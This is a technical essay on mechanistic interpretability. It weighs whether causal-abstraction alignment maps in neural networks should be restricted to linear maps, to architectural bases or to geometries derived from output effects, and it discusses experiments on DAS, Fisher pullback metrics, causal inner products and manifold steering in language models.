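The most common restriction is to linear maps. The usual argument is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it can read a variable stored along one direction in a single step. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, neuroscientists reason similarly when they fit linear regressions from recorded brain activity to the features of a computational model. If a linear map can decode some information, other parts of the brain can probably use it.

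This shows that linear storage would be convenient, not that networks have to use it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* objects that networks compute nonlinear functions, so we can't rule out nonlinear storage in advance. A layer of ReLU units can decode a nonlinear code in its normal computation. The architecture does give us the vector space, because the next layer's weights act on sums and multiples of states, but whether the network's variables occupy linear subspaces of that space is an empirical question.

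The clearest counterexample comes from the small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences. The direction of a vector records which symbol occurred, and its order of magnitude records the position. Suppose, in a simplified version, that symbol a is (1, 0), symbol b is (0, 1), and the network adds the first symbol at full size to the second at a tenth of its size. The four possible sequences then have these states:

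| Sequence | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | (1.1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (0.1, 1) | (0, 1.1) |

All four states lie on one line. Changing the second symbol moves the state a short way along it, and changing the first moves it ten times as far in the same direction. Because both changes share a direction, a linear patch can't copy the first symbol without also copying the second. A map that rounds numbers can easily separate the two symbols.

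The evidence from larger models is weaker. In 2023 Li and colleagues reported that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly, but Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly. Engels and colleagues found features that need more than one dimension, and *Parasite Features* cites a growing list of studies, several from 2026, that may go beyond the linear hypothesis. One of these is Feucht and colleagues' work on circles, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear patch can exchange a whole plane. Cases like this are evidence against the idea that each variable is stored along a single direction, but not against restricting the alignment map to linear maps.

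Linearity is a weak geometric assumption. It requires straight lines and flat planes but no lengths or angles, and every invertible linear reparametrisation preserves it. Researchers often add more geometric structure without much discussion. DAS adds an inner product by allowing only rotations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps to and from each layer that never lengthen a vector (their operator norm is at most 1), which requires a way to measure length.

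For one-dimensional patches, such a bound would lead straight back to DAS. The reading direction w and the writing direction v satisfy w·v = 1. If neither is longer than 1, then

1 = w·v ≤ |w||v| ≤ 1,

which is possible only if w and v are the same unit vector. The bound would therefore exclude the parasite that read with 1.5d + s, whose length is about 1.8. It would also exclude the one patch that worked in the sheared network, which read along (1, −1) and wrote along (1, 0).

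### Architecture

One can also divide the state according to how the network is built. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately distinguishes the neurons from other directions in the state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* uses the name *privileged bases hypothesis* for the idea that networks use these neurons to store information. The evidence for it is mostly indirect. Some coordinates take unusually large values, and Karpathy showed in 2015 that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the trained equality networks matched the expected algorithm only after a rotation.

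The residual stream is a harder case, because no activation function acts on its coordinates separately. But the unusually large values occur there too, so training can favour particular coordinates even where the architecture gives little reason for it.

Layers are less controversial as units, since each one finishes its computation before the next begins. But requiring the map to respect layers doesn't prevent triviality, because the theorem about unrestricted maps already uses a separate map for each layer and keeps the variables in their proper order. The triviality comes from letting those maps mix coordinates within a layer.

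In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) worked out how much of this freedom is harmless. They start from a layer whose coordinates are already divided into blocks, with one high-level variable assigned to each block, and consider interventions that set whole blocks. Any invertible change of coordinates inside a block preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks, and so does reordering the coordinates, as long as the assignment of variables moves with them. Every other change breaks at least one such abstraction.

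Their example has two blocks, each a single bit, x₁ and x₂. The new coordinates are y₁, the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, and y₂, which equals x₂. This change loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means setting y₁ to the current value of y₂, which is no longer a hard intervention. Recovering x₁ also takes both new coordinates. The two descriptions still make the same predictions if one translates the interventions too, so they are still related by an exact transformation, but not by a constructive abstraction.

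A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose there are four bits, x₁ to x₄, and the two high-level variables are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. If x₁ is replaced with x₁ ⊕ x₃ and x₂ with x₂ ⊕ x₃, then x₃ cancels out of the first variable, leaving it unchanged.

This result needs very little geometry. Changes within a block can be arbitrarily nonlinear, so neither lengths nor straight lines matter once the blocks are fixed. But the theorem assumes the blocks are given, and the architecture doesn't supply them in the residual stream.

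The accompanying experiment also reintroduces geometry. Zaghw and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that encode an input and then reconstruct it, on artificial data. Each of the two blocks had to store a concept, s, and a nuisance variable, u. Many values of a block therefore correspond to the same s, so setting s means choosing one of them. The team chose the value nearest to the current state, which requires a measure of distance.

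The researchers made each edit in one reference network and used fitted maps to transfer it to independently trained networks. Only four of the ten other networks reconstructed their inputs well enough to be included. In those four, the normalised squared error after an edit was between 0.009 and 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction without an edit. The edits transferred well, but the researchers had used labelled examples to match blocks with concepts, and the networks' design matched the way the data were generated.

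### Simplicity

An unrestricted map can succeed by acting as a lookup table, so penalising complicated maps seems natural. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recounts several versions of this idea that researchers tried with probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) controlled for a probe's capacity to memorise by also testing it on arbitrary labels. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) explicitly measured the trade-off between complexity and accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020) used *minimum description length*, which in effect penalises the probe's complexity as well as its mistakes. Others avoided labelled training data.

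Description length separates the extreme cases. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 free parameters however many inputs there are, while the table in the theorem needs an entry for every combination of values that an exchange can produce. But the length of a description depends on the language used. After a nonlinear reparametrisation of the hidden states, a map that was a single matrix may need many layers to express. Ranking maps by simplicity therefore requires a prior choice of coordinates and basic operations. The network's own activations and weights are a sensible choice, but choosing them is another appeal to architecture.

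It's also hard to tell how complicated a map has to be, because a search can fail even when the map is complicated enough. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a RevNet on an untrained Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. Had they stopped at step 5,000, they might have concluded that the map was too simple. For the small models, the search also worked only with higher numerical precision and a different learning rate.

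Using untrained networks as controls doesn't require a definition of simplicity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, the model's states correlated "significantly" with sentiment, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

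Correcting for multiple comparisons would address the correlations. For the probe, the paper recommends comparing the trained network with a randomised one under the same analysis. One can also randomise a single block of the network, rotate a representation at random, or use a partly trained network.

In the Pythia name task, rotations pass this check, but the RevNet fails it because it also matched the untrained models. The control assumes no geometry, but it gives a reason to prefer the linear maps in this case.

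However, it can't show which of two explanations of the same trained network is right. The RevNet also matched networks to an algorithm they had been trained not to follow, and a comparison with random weights wouldn't necessarily reveal this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of such ambiguity. Sometimes many explanations fit because the class of explanations is too large, and restricting it helps. In other cases the network really has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour. Restricting the map can't remove those pathways, and the remedy is more targeted interventions.

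### Stricter tests

One could also replace IIA with a test that is harder to pass, instead of restricting the map. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares IIA with more than thirty other measures on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level descriptions are known. The systems include a gas of particles described by a gas law, a population of predators and prey, and the MOS 6502 processor. For each system, the paper also includes incorrect descriptions that a good measure should reject.

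Their own measure, the *causal abstraction error* (CAE), takes the average disagreement between the two models over sampled interventions:

CAE = E[ D( high-level result, translated low-level result ) ],

where D measures how far apart two results are. Unlike IIA, CAE can also compare intermediate variables, and it includes a *faithfulness* test. The experimenter fills the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out with random values. If those parts are irrelevant, as the explanation implies, nothing should change, so any change adds to the error.

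In six small experiments with deliberately hidden faults, CAE detected all six and IIA only two. Without the faithfulness test, CAE missed two of the six. On most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an incorrect description, but rare errors took more. In a transformer built to rank the numbers in a list, the incorrect description failed only when the first number was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the list.

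These results are a good reason not to rely on IIA alone. But the team built every translation by hand, so the benchmark tests how well a measure evaluates a given translation. It doesn't test whether a translation designed to pass would succeed. Méloux and colleagues say that CAE by itself doesn't rule out gerrymandered maps.

The hand-built match for XOR shows why. In that match, p ≥ 1 meant that OR was true and q ≥ 1 meant that AND was true, so the algorithm predicts an output of 1 exactly when p ≥ 1 and q < 1. We can pair the labels (p, q) that meet this condition one-to-one with the states for which the network outputs 1, and the remaining labels with the remaining states, because each of these sets contains as many points as the whole plane. The four natural states can keep their labels. The new match passes for every value of p and q, including values that no input produces, and it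 leaves no unused coordinate for a faithfulness test to disturb.

Méloux and colleagues require each variable to have its own units, which would block this match. Researchers can learn from the engineers' design which wires in a simulated processor belong together, but they usually have to work out for themselves which units belong together in a trained network.

### Generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard count a match as implementation even when the alignment map is unrestricted, and they suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling the network. But they say a claim of implementation can be true without being a good explanation.

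A perfect match would be nearly all we could ask for, they argue, if we wanted to explain only one fixed list of inputs and outputs. But we almost always want to use a small sample of what a system does to work out what it would do in other cases or after more training, and the task itself is often only vaguely defined. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If our explanation is that the child checks each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to manage with arrows pointing up and down as well. If the child fails with the arrows, they have probably learned something narrower.

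The argument works against lookup tables like the map in the proof. That map gives control only over cases someone has already worked out, so it has no entry for a new input such as arrows. A map that picks out variables the network itself uses should handle arrows, because the network has to process them with the same mechanisms it uses for other inputs.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether causal variables help with prediction. They tried to predict whether a model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer a prompt correctly. For each of five tasks, they changed the prompts in two ways that shouldn't matter, such as giving prices in lira instead of dollars.

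Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts from an algorithm and a subspace that DAS has found for one of the algorithm's variables. To judge whether the model will answer a new prompt correctly, it copies the variable's value from that prompt into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the answers change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly, so the method predicts a correct answer.

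They compared this with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained on the prompt's last token to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows one change for each task and the best version of each method.

| Task and change | Llama's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
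|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name task, different language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, added distractor | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Instruction following, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. The advantage appears mainly when the prompts change. On unaltered price prompts, the last-token probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91. Changing the currency cut the probe's score by a third but hardly affected the simulation's. The method helped least where the algorithm was vague, as with the multiple-choice questions, which range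 from law to algebra. On the unaltered versions of these, confidence did slightly better (0.81 against 0.79).

This is the best evidence so far that causal variables can predict behaviour that researchers haven't yet observed. It supports the general position of Geiger, Harding and Icard, who cite it, but it doesn't show that free maps predict badly. Every subspace in the study came from a rotation, so the study didn't compare rotations with nonlinear maps.

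Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that gerrymandered maps are hard to find anyway, and write that the relevant interventions "could not even be learned" with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true of only some of the original experiments. The RevNet failed on the variable that copies the first object in the equality task, but it succeeded on the equality relations and even on untrained Pythia models, so the difficulty of learning such maps does not reliably rule them out.

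Performance on new inputs was a better ground for restricting the alignment map. The RevNet's match with the untrained Pythia model failed when tested on unfamiliar names, but its match with the trained model held. The test therefore gave no reason to prefer linear maps for the trained model.

Generalisation can serve as a criterion without presupposing a geometry, but we still have to judge which new inputs belong to the same task, for example by deciding that currency is irrelevant to comparing prices. If linear maps turned out to predict new behaviour better than other maps, we could justify using them with evidence about the network rather than an assumption about the space.

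Huang and colleagues found that subspaces with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers had high IIA and were still poor predictors, probably because the model computes those variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues propose choosing between subspaces with similar IIA by how well they predict correctness. Comparing a rotation with a RevNet in the same way, on a trained model and with altered prompts, would test the case for linearity directly.

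## Geometry derived from causal effects

Distributed alignment search takes its lengths and angles from whatever coordinates a network has after training. One could instead derive them from the causal effects of hidden states, counting two states as close whenever the later layers turn them into similar outputs. Geometry would then result from causal structure, so a causal test wouldn't have to assume it.

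### A metric pulled back from the output

A language model's output is a probability distribution p over possible next tokens. A standard measure of how far another distribution q is from p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose an experimenter changes a hidden state by a small amount δ. The divergence between the old and new outputs starts at its minimum of zero, so it has no term proportional to δ, and the leading term is quadratic:

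KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀFJ.

A small change δ to a hidden state has length √(δᵀGδ), where G = JᵀFJ. J is the Jacobian of the later layers, which gives the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the state. F is the Fisher information, which measures how fast the output distribution changes with the logits and equals diag(p) − ppᵀ for token probabilities p. Mathematicians call G a *pullback* because it carries a measure of distance from the outputs back to the hidden states. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that G is the exact second derivative, at δ = 0, of the divergence between the original and changed output distributions, even if the later layers are nonlinear.

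With only two tokens, F for the difference between their logits is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. Raising that difference by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.00125 if the tokens are equally likely, but about 0.00005 if one of them has a probability of 99%. The length of the same movement of a hidden state can therefore depend on the input.

Reparametrisation doesn't affect these lengths. If every state h becomes Qh, the change δ becomes Qδ and the Jacobian J becomes JQ⁻¹, so their product is still Jδ. The sheared network from earlier is an example. Suppose it outputs a, and the two states have a = 1, b = 0 and a = 3, b = 2. The output is a single number, so we can treat it as the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which makes F equal to 1.

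| | Original network | Sheared network |
|---|---|---|
| States | (1, 0) and (3, 2) | (1, 0) and (5, 2) |
| Difference between them | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Jacobian | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Ordinary distance | 2.83 | 4.47 |
| Pulled-back distance | 2 | 2 |

In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian varies from state to state, so the distance between two remote states is the summed length of small steps along the shortest path between them.

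We still have to choose how to measure differences between outputs. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) compares three measures, based on the straight-line distance between probability vectors, the angle between them, and the Fisher information. Only the Fisher measure matches the divergence between output distributions. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) cites a more general argument for this measure. Up to scale, it is the only one that stays the same when we summarise data without losing information about which distribution produced them.

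The Fisher measure is better justified than the ordinary inner product on hidden states. It still depends on choices about the outputs, though these are easier to defend than choices about the hidden states. Someone has to decide what counts as the output, such as the next token or the whole answer. The measure also ignores what the tokens mean. If "large" and "small" start out equally likely, moving some probability from "big" to "large" counts as much as moving the same amount from "big" to "small".

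### What the output leaves undetermined

In the example, the distance between the states (1, 0) and (1, 7) is zero because b has no effect on the output. That's right if we only care about this output. But we then can't use the pulled-back metric to compare values of b, even if the network uses b for something else, such as predicting a later word.

The metric is also local. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) describes G as measuring which changes to a state are "locally visible" in the prediction. A ReLU unit well below its threshold has a derivative of zero, so moving towards the threshold adds no length until the unit becomes active. G can therefore omit the inactive pathways behind some misleading patches at the states where an experimenter starts.

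In trained models, most directions have little effect on the next token. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of G, roughly the number of directions that account for most of it. In GPT-2 Small, the median was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or fewer than about eight directions, although the approximation they used for these models had already limited G to 50 directions.

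Wang, Zhao and colleagues use G to steer models. A probe supplies a reading direction q, but steering requires a writing direction, and adding q to the state treats the two as the same. Their method instead finds the change that raises the probe's reading by a given amount while disturbing the output as little as possible. If G has an inverse, this change is proportional to G⁻¹q. The method thus uses causal effects on the output to match reading and writing directions, whereas DAS uses the ordinary inner product.

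In the early and middle layers, this worked better than using the ordinary inner product in the same procedure. The team changed verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens shifted relative to one another. The shift was larger with the ordinary inner product, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama and 2.5 in Qwen. The difference wasn't significant in the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models. Some advantage was to be expected, because the team scored the side effects by KL divergence, which G approximates. But the experiment does show that the approximation remains useful for changes much larger than those it describes exactly.

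However, G has no inverse if some directions have no effect, so in practice researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix. This brings back the ordinary inner product. Adding 0.1 times the identity in the shear example makes the squared distances 4 + 0.8 in the original network and 4 + 2 in the sheared one, so the distances (2.19 and 2.45) no longer agree. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, call the added term "a structural part of the metric" and not just a numerical convenience. It alone determines length along directions that don't affect the output.

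A metric doesn't divide a state into variables either. Suppose the network outputs a + 10b, so that J is (1, 10). If we use G to match the reading direction to a writing direction v, we get Gv, which is always a multiple of (1, 10). Every such patch therefore reads a + 10b and gives the patched network the source's whole output, so none of them can exchange a alone.

More outputs would only partly help. If the network outputs both a and b, G can be the identity matrix, and the directions for a and b are orthogonal, but infinitely many other pairs of directions in the plane are orthogonal too. We can't identify the right pair from the inner product alone, so we would still need interchange interventions and an algorithm to test to find the variables.

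### The causal inner product

An earlier proposal starts from concepts instead of outputs. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) looked for an inner product on the vectors at a language model's last step. The model represents a text by a final hidden state λ and each token y by an *unembedding vector* γ(y), and the token's logit is λ·γ(y). One can reparametrise this step without changing any probability, so training doesn't determine an inner product, and choosing one requires a further principle.

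They hold that concepts that can vary freely should be orthogonal. They call two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values makes sense. For example, male/female and English/French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. A *causal inner product* makes the directions for any two separable concepts orthogonal.

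"Causal" means something different here than in an interchange intervention. Park, Choe and Veitch treat a concept as a hidden variable that the text influences and that influences the next word. Whether two concepts are separable is a judgement about language, not about how one hidden state depends on another, and a researcher could make it without running the model.

To estimate the inner product, they assume that learning one concept's value for a random word in the vocabulary says little about the value of a separable concept. If a random word is French, for instance, it's still about as likely to refer to a man as to a woman. Given enough separable concepts, this narrows the possible inner products to a family with one free positive number for each dimension. They set all these numbers to 1 and say that they have no principle for doing so. The result is

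⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Using it amounts to whitening the vectors first.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, with vectors (0, 0) for "king", (2, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (3, 1) for "reine". The direction from male to female is (2, 0) and the direction from English to French is (1, 1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.71. The covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). The new inner product of the two directions is (2, −2)·(1, 1) = 0, so they are orthogonal under it.

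This also gives a writing direction for gender, (2, −2). Adding it to a hidden state raises the logits of "queen" and "reine" by 4 and leaves those of "king" and "roi" unchanged. Adding (2, 0) instead raises "queen" by 4, "roi" by 2 and "reine" by 6, which also makes French more likely. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that any causal inner product converts reading directions into writing directions in this way.

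The estimate passes the reparametrisation test because the covariance changes along with the vectors. It is also closely related to the pulled-back metric G, which at the last layer is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with each token weighted by its current probability. If λ is zero, every token is equally likely and the two covariances are the same. The causal inner product therefore uses the same conversion for every text, the one the pulled-back metric gives when all tokens are equally likely. It replaces the choice of coordinates with a choice of concepts and a vocabulary in which rare and common tokens count equally.

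### What the orthogonality shows

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the estimate on LLaMA-2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. They took 22 from a standard set of word analogies and added four pairs of languages and a contrast between common and uncommon words. For 26 of the 27, differences such as "queen" minus "king" lined up with the concept's average direction more closely than differences between random words did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, and the exceptions mostly made sense. Verb concepts overlapped with one another, and capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all its nouns.

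But a table of values close to zero is weak evidence that an inner product respects meaning, because near-orthogonality is easy to get. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016. Whitening adds to the effect. If a model had just one more word than it had dimensions, whitening would make all the words equidistant, so the difference between any two words would be exactly orthogonal to the difference between any other two, whatever the words meant. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens, so this result doesn't apply to it exactly. The overlaps are more informative because we wouldn't expect them to occur by chance.

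The steering test adds less than it seems to, because it checks only how the unembedding vectors are arranged and involves no computation inside the network. Park, Choe and Veitch added the male-to-female writing direction to the hidden state for "Long live the". "Queen" overtook "king", which eventually dropped out of the five most likely words, while the odds of "King" against "king" stayed the same. But logits at the last layer are weighted sums of the hidden state, so adding a vector changes the log-odds of two words by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the text and can be calculated from the unembedding vectors alone.

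All three researchers were more critical of such tests in a later paper, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), which points out that the log-odds of a few chosen words can change as intended while probability moves to other words. They steered Gemma-3-4B on a sentence ending "to build and" to change the form of the next verb. Adding a probe's direction moved probability to the unrelated word "to". Using the probability-weighted covariance instead moved it more directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". But if the model expects only "father" or "uncle", this covariance contains no direction from "father" to "mother", so Park, Nief and colleagues also have to add a multiple of the identity.

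In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extended the original test to the 28 pairwise contrasts among eight European languages and to three other concepts, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Contrasts with no language in common were mostly close to orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues concede that whitening in many dimensions can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they examine the deviations from it and find that these follow known relationships between languages.

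Their contrasts also fit the original definition poorly. A word normally has one language, so the choice between English and French can't vary independently of the choice between German and Spanish, and the definition doesn't predict that the two contrasts are orthogonal. A simpler explanation may be that the average vectors for the eight languages are about equally far apart, which would make contrasts with no language in common orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues' steering shifted the odds of individual words fairly consistently but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

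### Curves of states and curves of outputs

The strongest recent case for geometry comes from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), a study that intervenes on geometry. The researchers asked whether a model's natural states form a curve that corresponds to a curve of natural outputs. A *manifold* is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat close up.

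Most of their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They took the hidden states at layer 28 and reduced them to the 64 dimensions with the most variation. They averaged the states with the same correct answer and fitted a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the seven averages in order, returning from Sunday to Monday. For the outputs, they took the square roots of the probabilities of the seven days and an "other" category. The straight-line distance between two such lists, divided by √2, is the *Hellinger distance*, which for small changes is proportional to the Fisher measure. They fitted a second curve through the averages of these lists. They did the same for months, letters of the alphabet and ages, using open curves for the last two.

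If distances along the curve of natural hidden states are proportional to distances along the curve of natural outputs, the curves are *isometric* up to scale. Wurgaft and colleagues measured this by correlating the two sets of distances. They then steered the model by replacing its hidden state with 50 successive points between one answer and another, either along the curve of states or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. Finally, they used an optimiser to find hidden states that produced a path along the output curve, and checked how well these fitted the curve of natural states.

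| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from natural outputs, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from natural outputs, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Fit to the curve of states (R²), optimised path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
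| Fit to the curve of states (R²), straight path | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The correlations are the weakest part of this evidence. On an open curve, the distance from age 20 to age 60 is the sum of the forty gaps between consecutive ages. If the gaps are roughly even, distances along both curves mostly reflect how many ages lie in between, which makes a high correlation almost inevitable. The researchers supplied the order of the ages when they fitted the curves, and curves through the same ages in a scrambled order would tend to correlate highly for much the same reason. Straight-line distances between states unsurprisingly did worse, since they were compared with distances along the output curve.

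The steering results are better evidence. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday made first Tuesday and then Wednesday the likely answer, whereas straight paths tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours. On average, straight paths deviated from the natural outputs about 2.8 times as far. These results show the causal effect that states between the natural ones have on the later layers.

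The comparison between the straight and spline paths does not require Euclidean geometry, although Wurgaft and colleagues describe it as a failure of Euclidean geometry. A straight line stays straight after a shear, and a cubic spline through a set of points moves with the points under any linear change of coordinates, provided that its parameter spacing stays the same. Apart from the initial reduction to 64 dimensions, both paths would therefore pass through the same states in a sheared copy of the network and produce the same outputs. The methods differ in which states they visit. However, the lengths along the curve, and therefore the correlations, do depend on the coordinates.

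The study also covers a model trained to predict video frames of a car on a hill, where the correlation was 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 along a straight line. The researchers calculated the "output", a distribution over positions, from the distances between the hidden state and the average state for each position, so some agreement between states and outputs was built in. The decoded images don't have this problem. They showed the car moving smoothly when the hidden states followed the curve, but blurred or ambiguously placed when they followed the straight line.

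Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that coordinates along such manifolds are the right units for causal analysis, and that fitting the manifolds to natural states would help rule out the arbitrary maps that make causal abstraction trivial. A smooth curve through averages leaves less freedom than a lookup table, but the method still needs a list of answers, their order, and whether that order forms a loop. Oozeer and colleagues say that the labels and the choice about the loop both matter.

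Oozeer and colleagues tried to do without them. They trained a network to map hidden states to points whose distances match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs, then steered along the shortest paths that this map implies. Their paths stayed closer to natural outputs than the fitted curves did for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their method replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the state, while steering along the fitted curves changed only 64 dimensions. Their method also still requires a list of the tokens that count as answers. They say that pulling back a metric reduces the choice of a metric to the choice of a target space, which fairly describes this whole family of methods.

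### Whether the model computes with the circle

A curve can control a model's answers even if the model does not use it to compute them. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28, close to the end of the network, and left manipulating intermediate variables to future work. Feucht and colleagues, many of whom worked on both studies, had examined earlier stages of the same model's computation on similar questions. They found ordinary addition and no circle of months at the position that produces the answer.

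Their interventions locate the addition in the MLP of layer 18. Just before this MLP, DAS could exchange the starting month or the number of months to add with an accuracy above 95%. Just after it, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace for the answer appeared. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the MLP, in groups that each handle a circle with a different period.

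The two studies are compatible. The circle at layer 28 describes how the model represents an answer it has already worked out, and changing the state there changes the answer in an orderly way. Feucht and colleagues' evidence is weaker for the number circles, which they had to enlarge tenfold to steer the model. This suggests that these circles alone may not fully determine what later layers do.

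Feucht and colleagues' results also show how an output-based geometry can hide a variable. "One month after August" and "thirteen months after August" have the same answer, September, but the sums are 9 and 21. If we compare the layer 18 states by the months they lead to, these two belong in the same place, and averaging states by correct answer would merge them. But when Feucht and colleagues copied such states into ordinary addition problems, the model tended to give different numbers for them. Sometimes its answer was 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, perhaps because counting months never requires the hundreds digit. If these answers count as correct, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases. Even when the copied state came from a month question that the model had answered wrongly, it led to the right sum 63% of the time.

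The distance between the states for 9 and 21 therefore depends on the question the model is answering. A researcher could average over many questions, or count two states as different if any question separates them, but both approaches require choosing a set of questions. A researcher who used only the month questions would have no reason to separate 9 from 21, although that difference is part of how the model reaches its answer.
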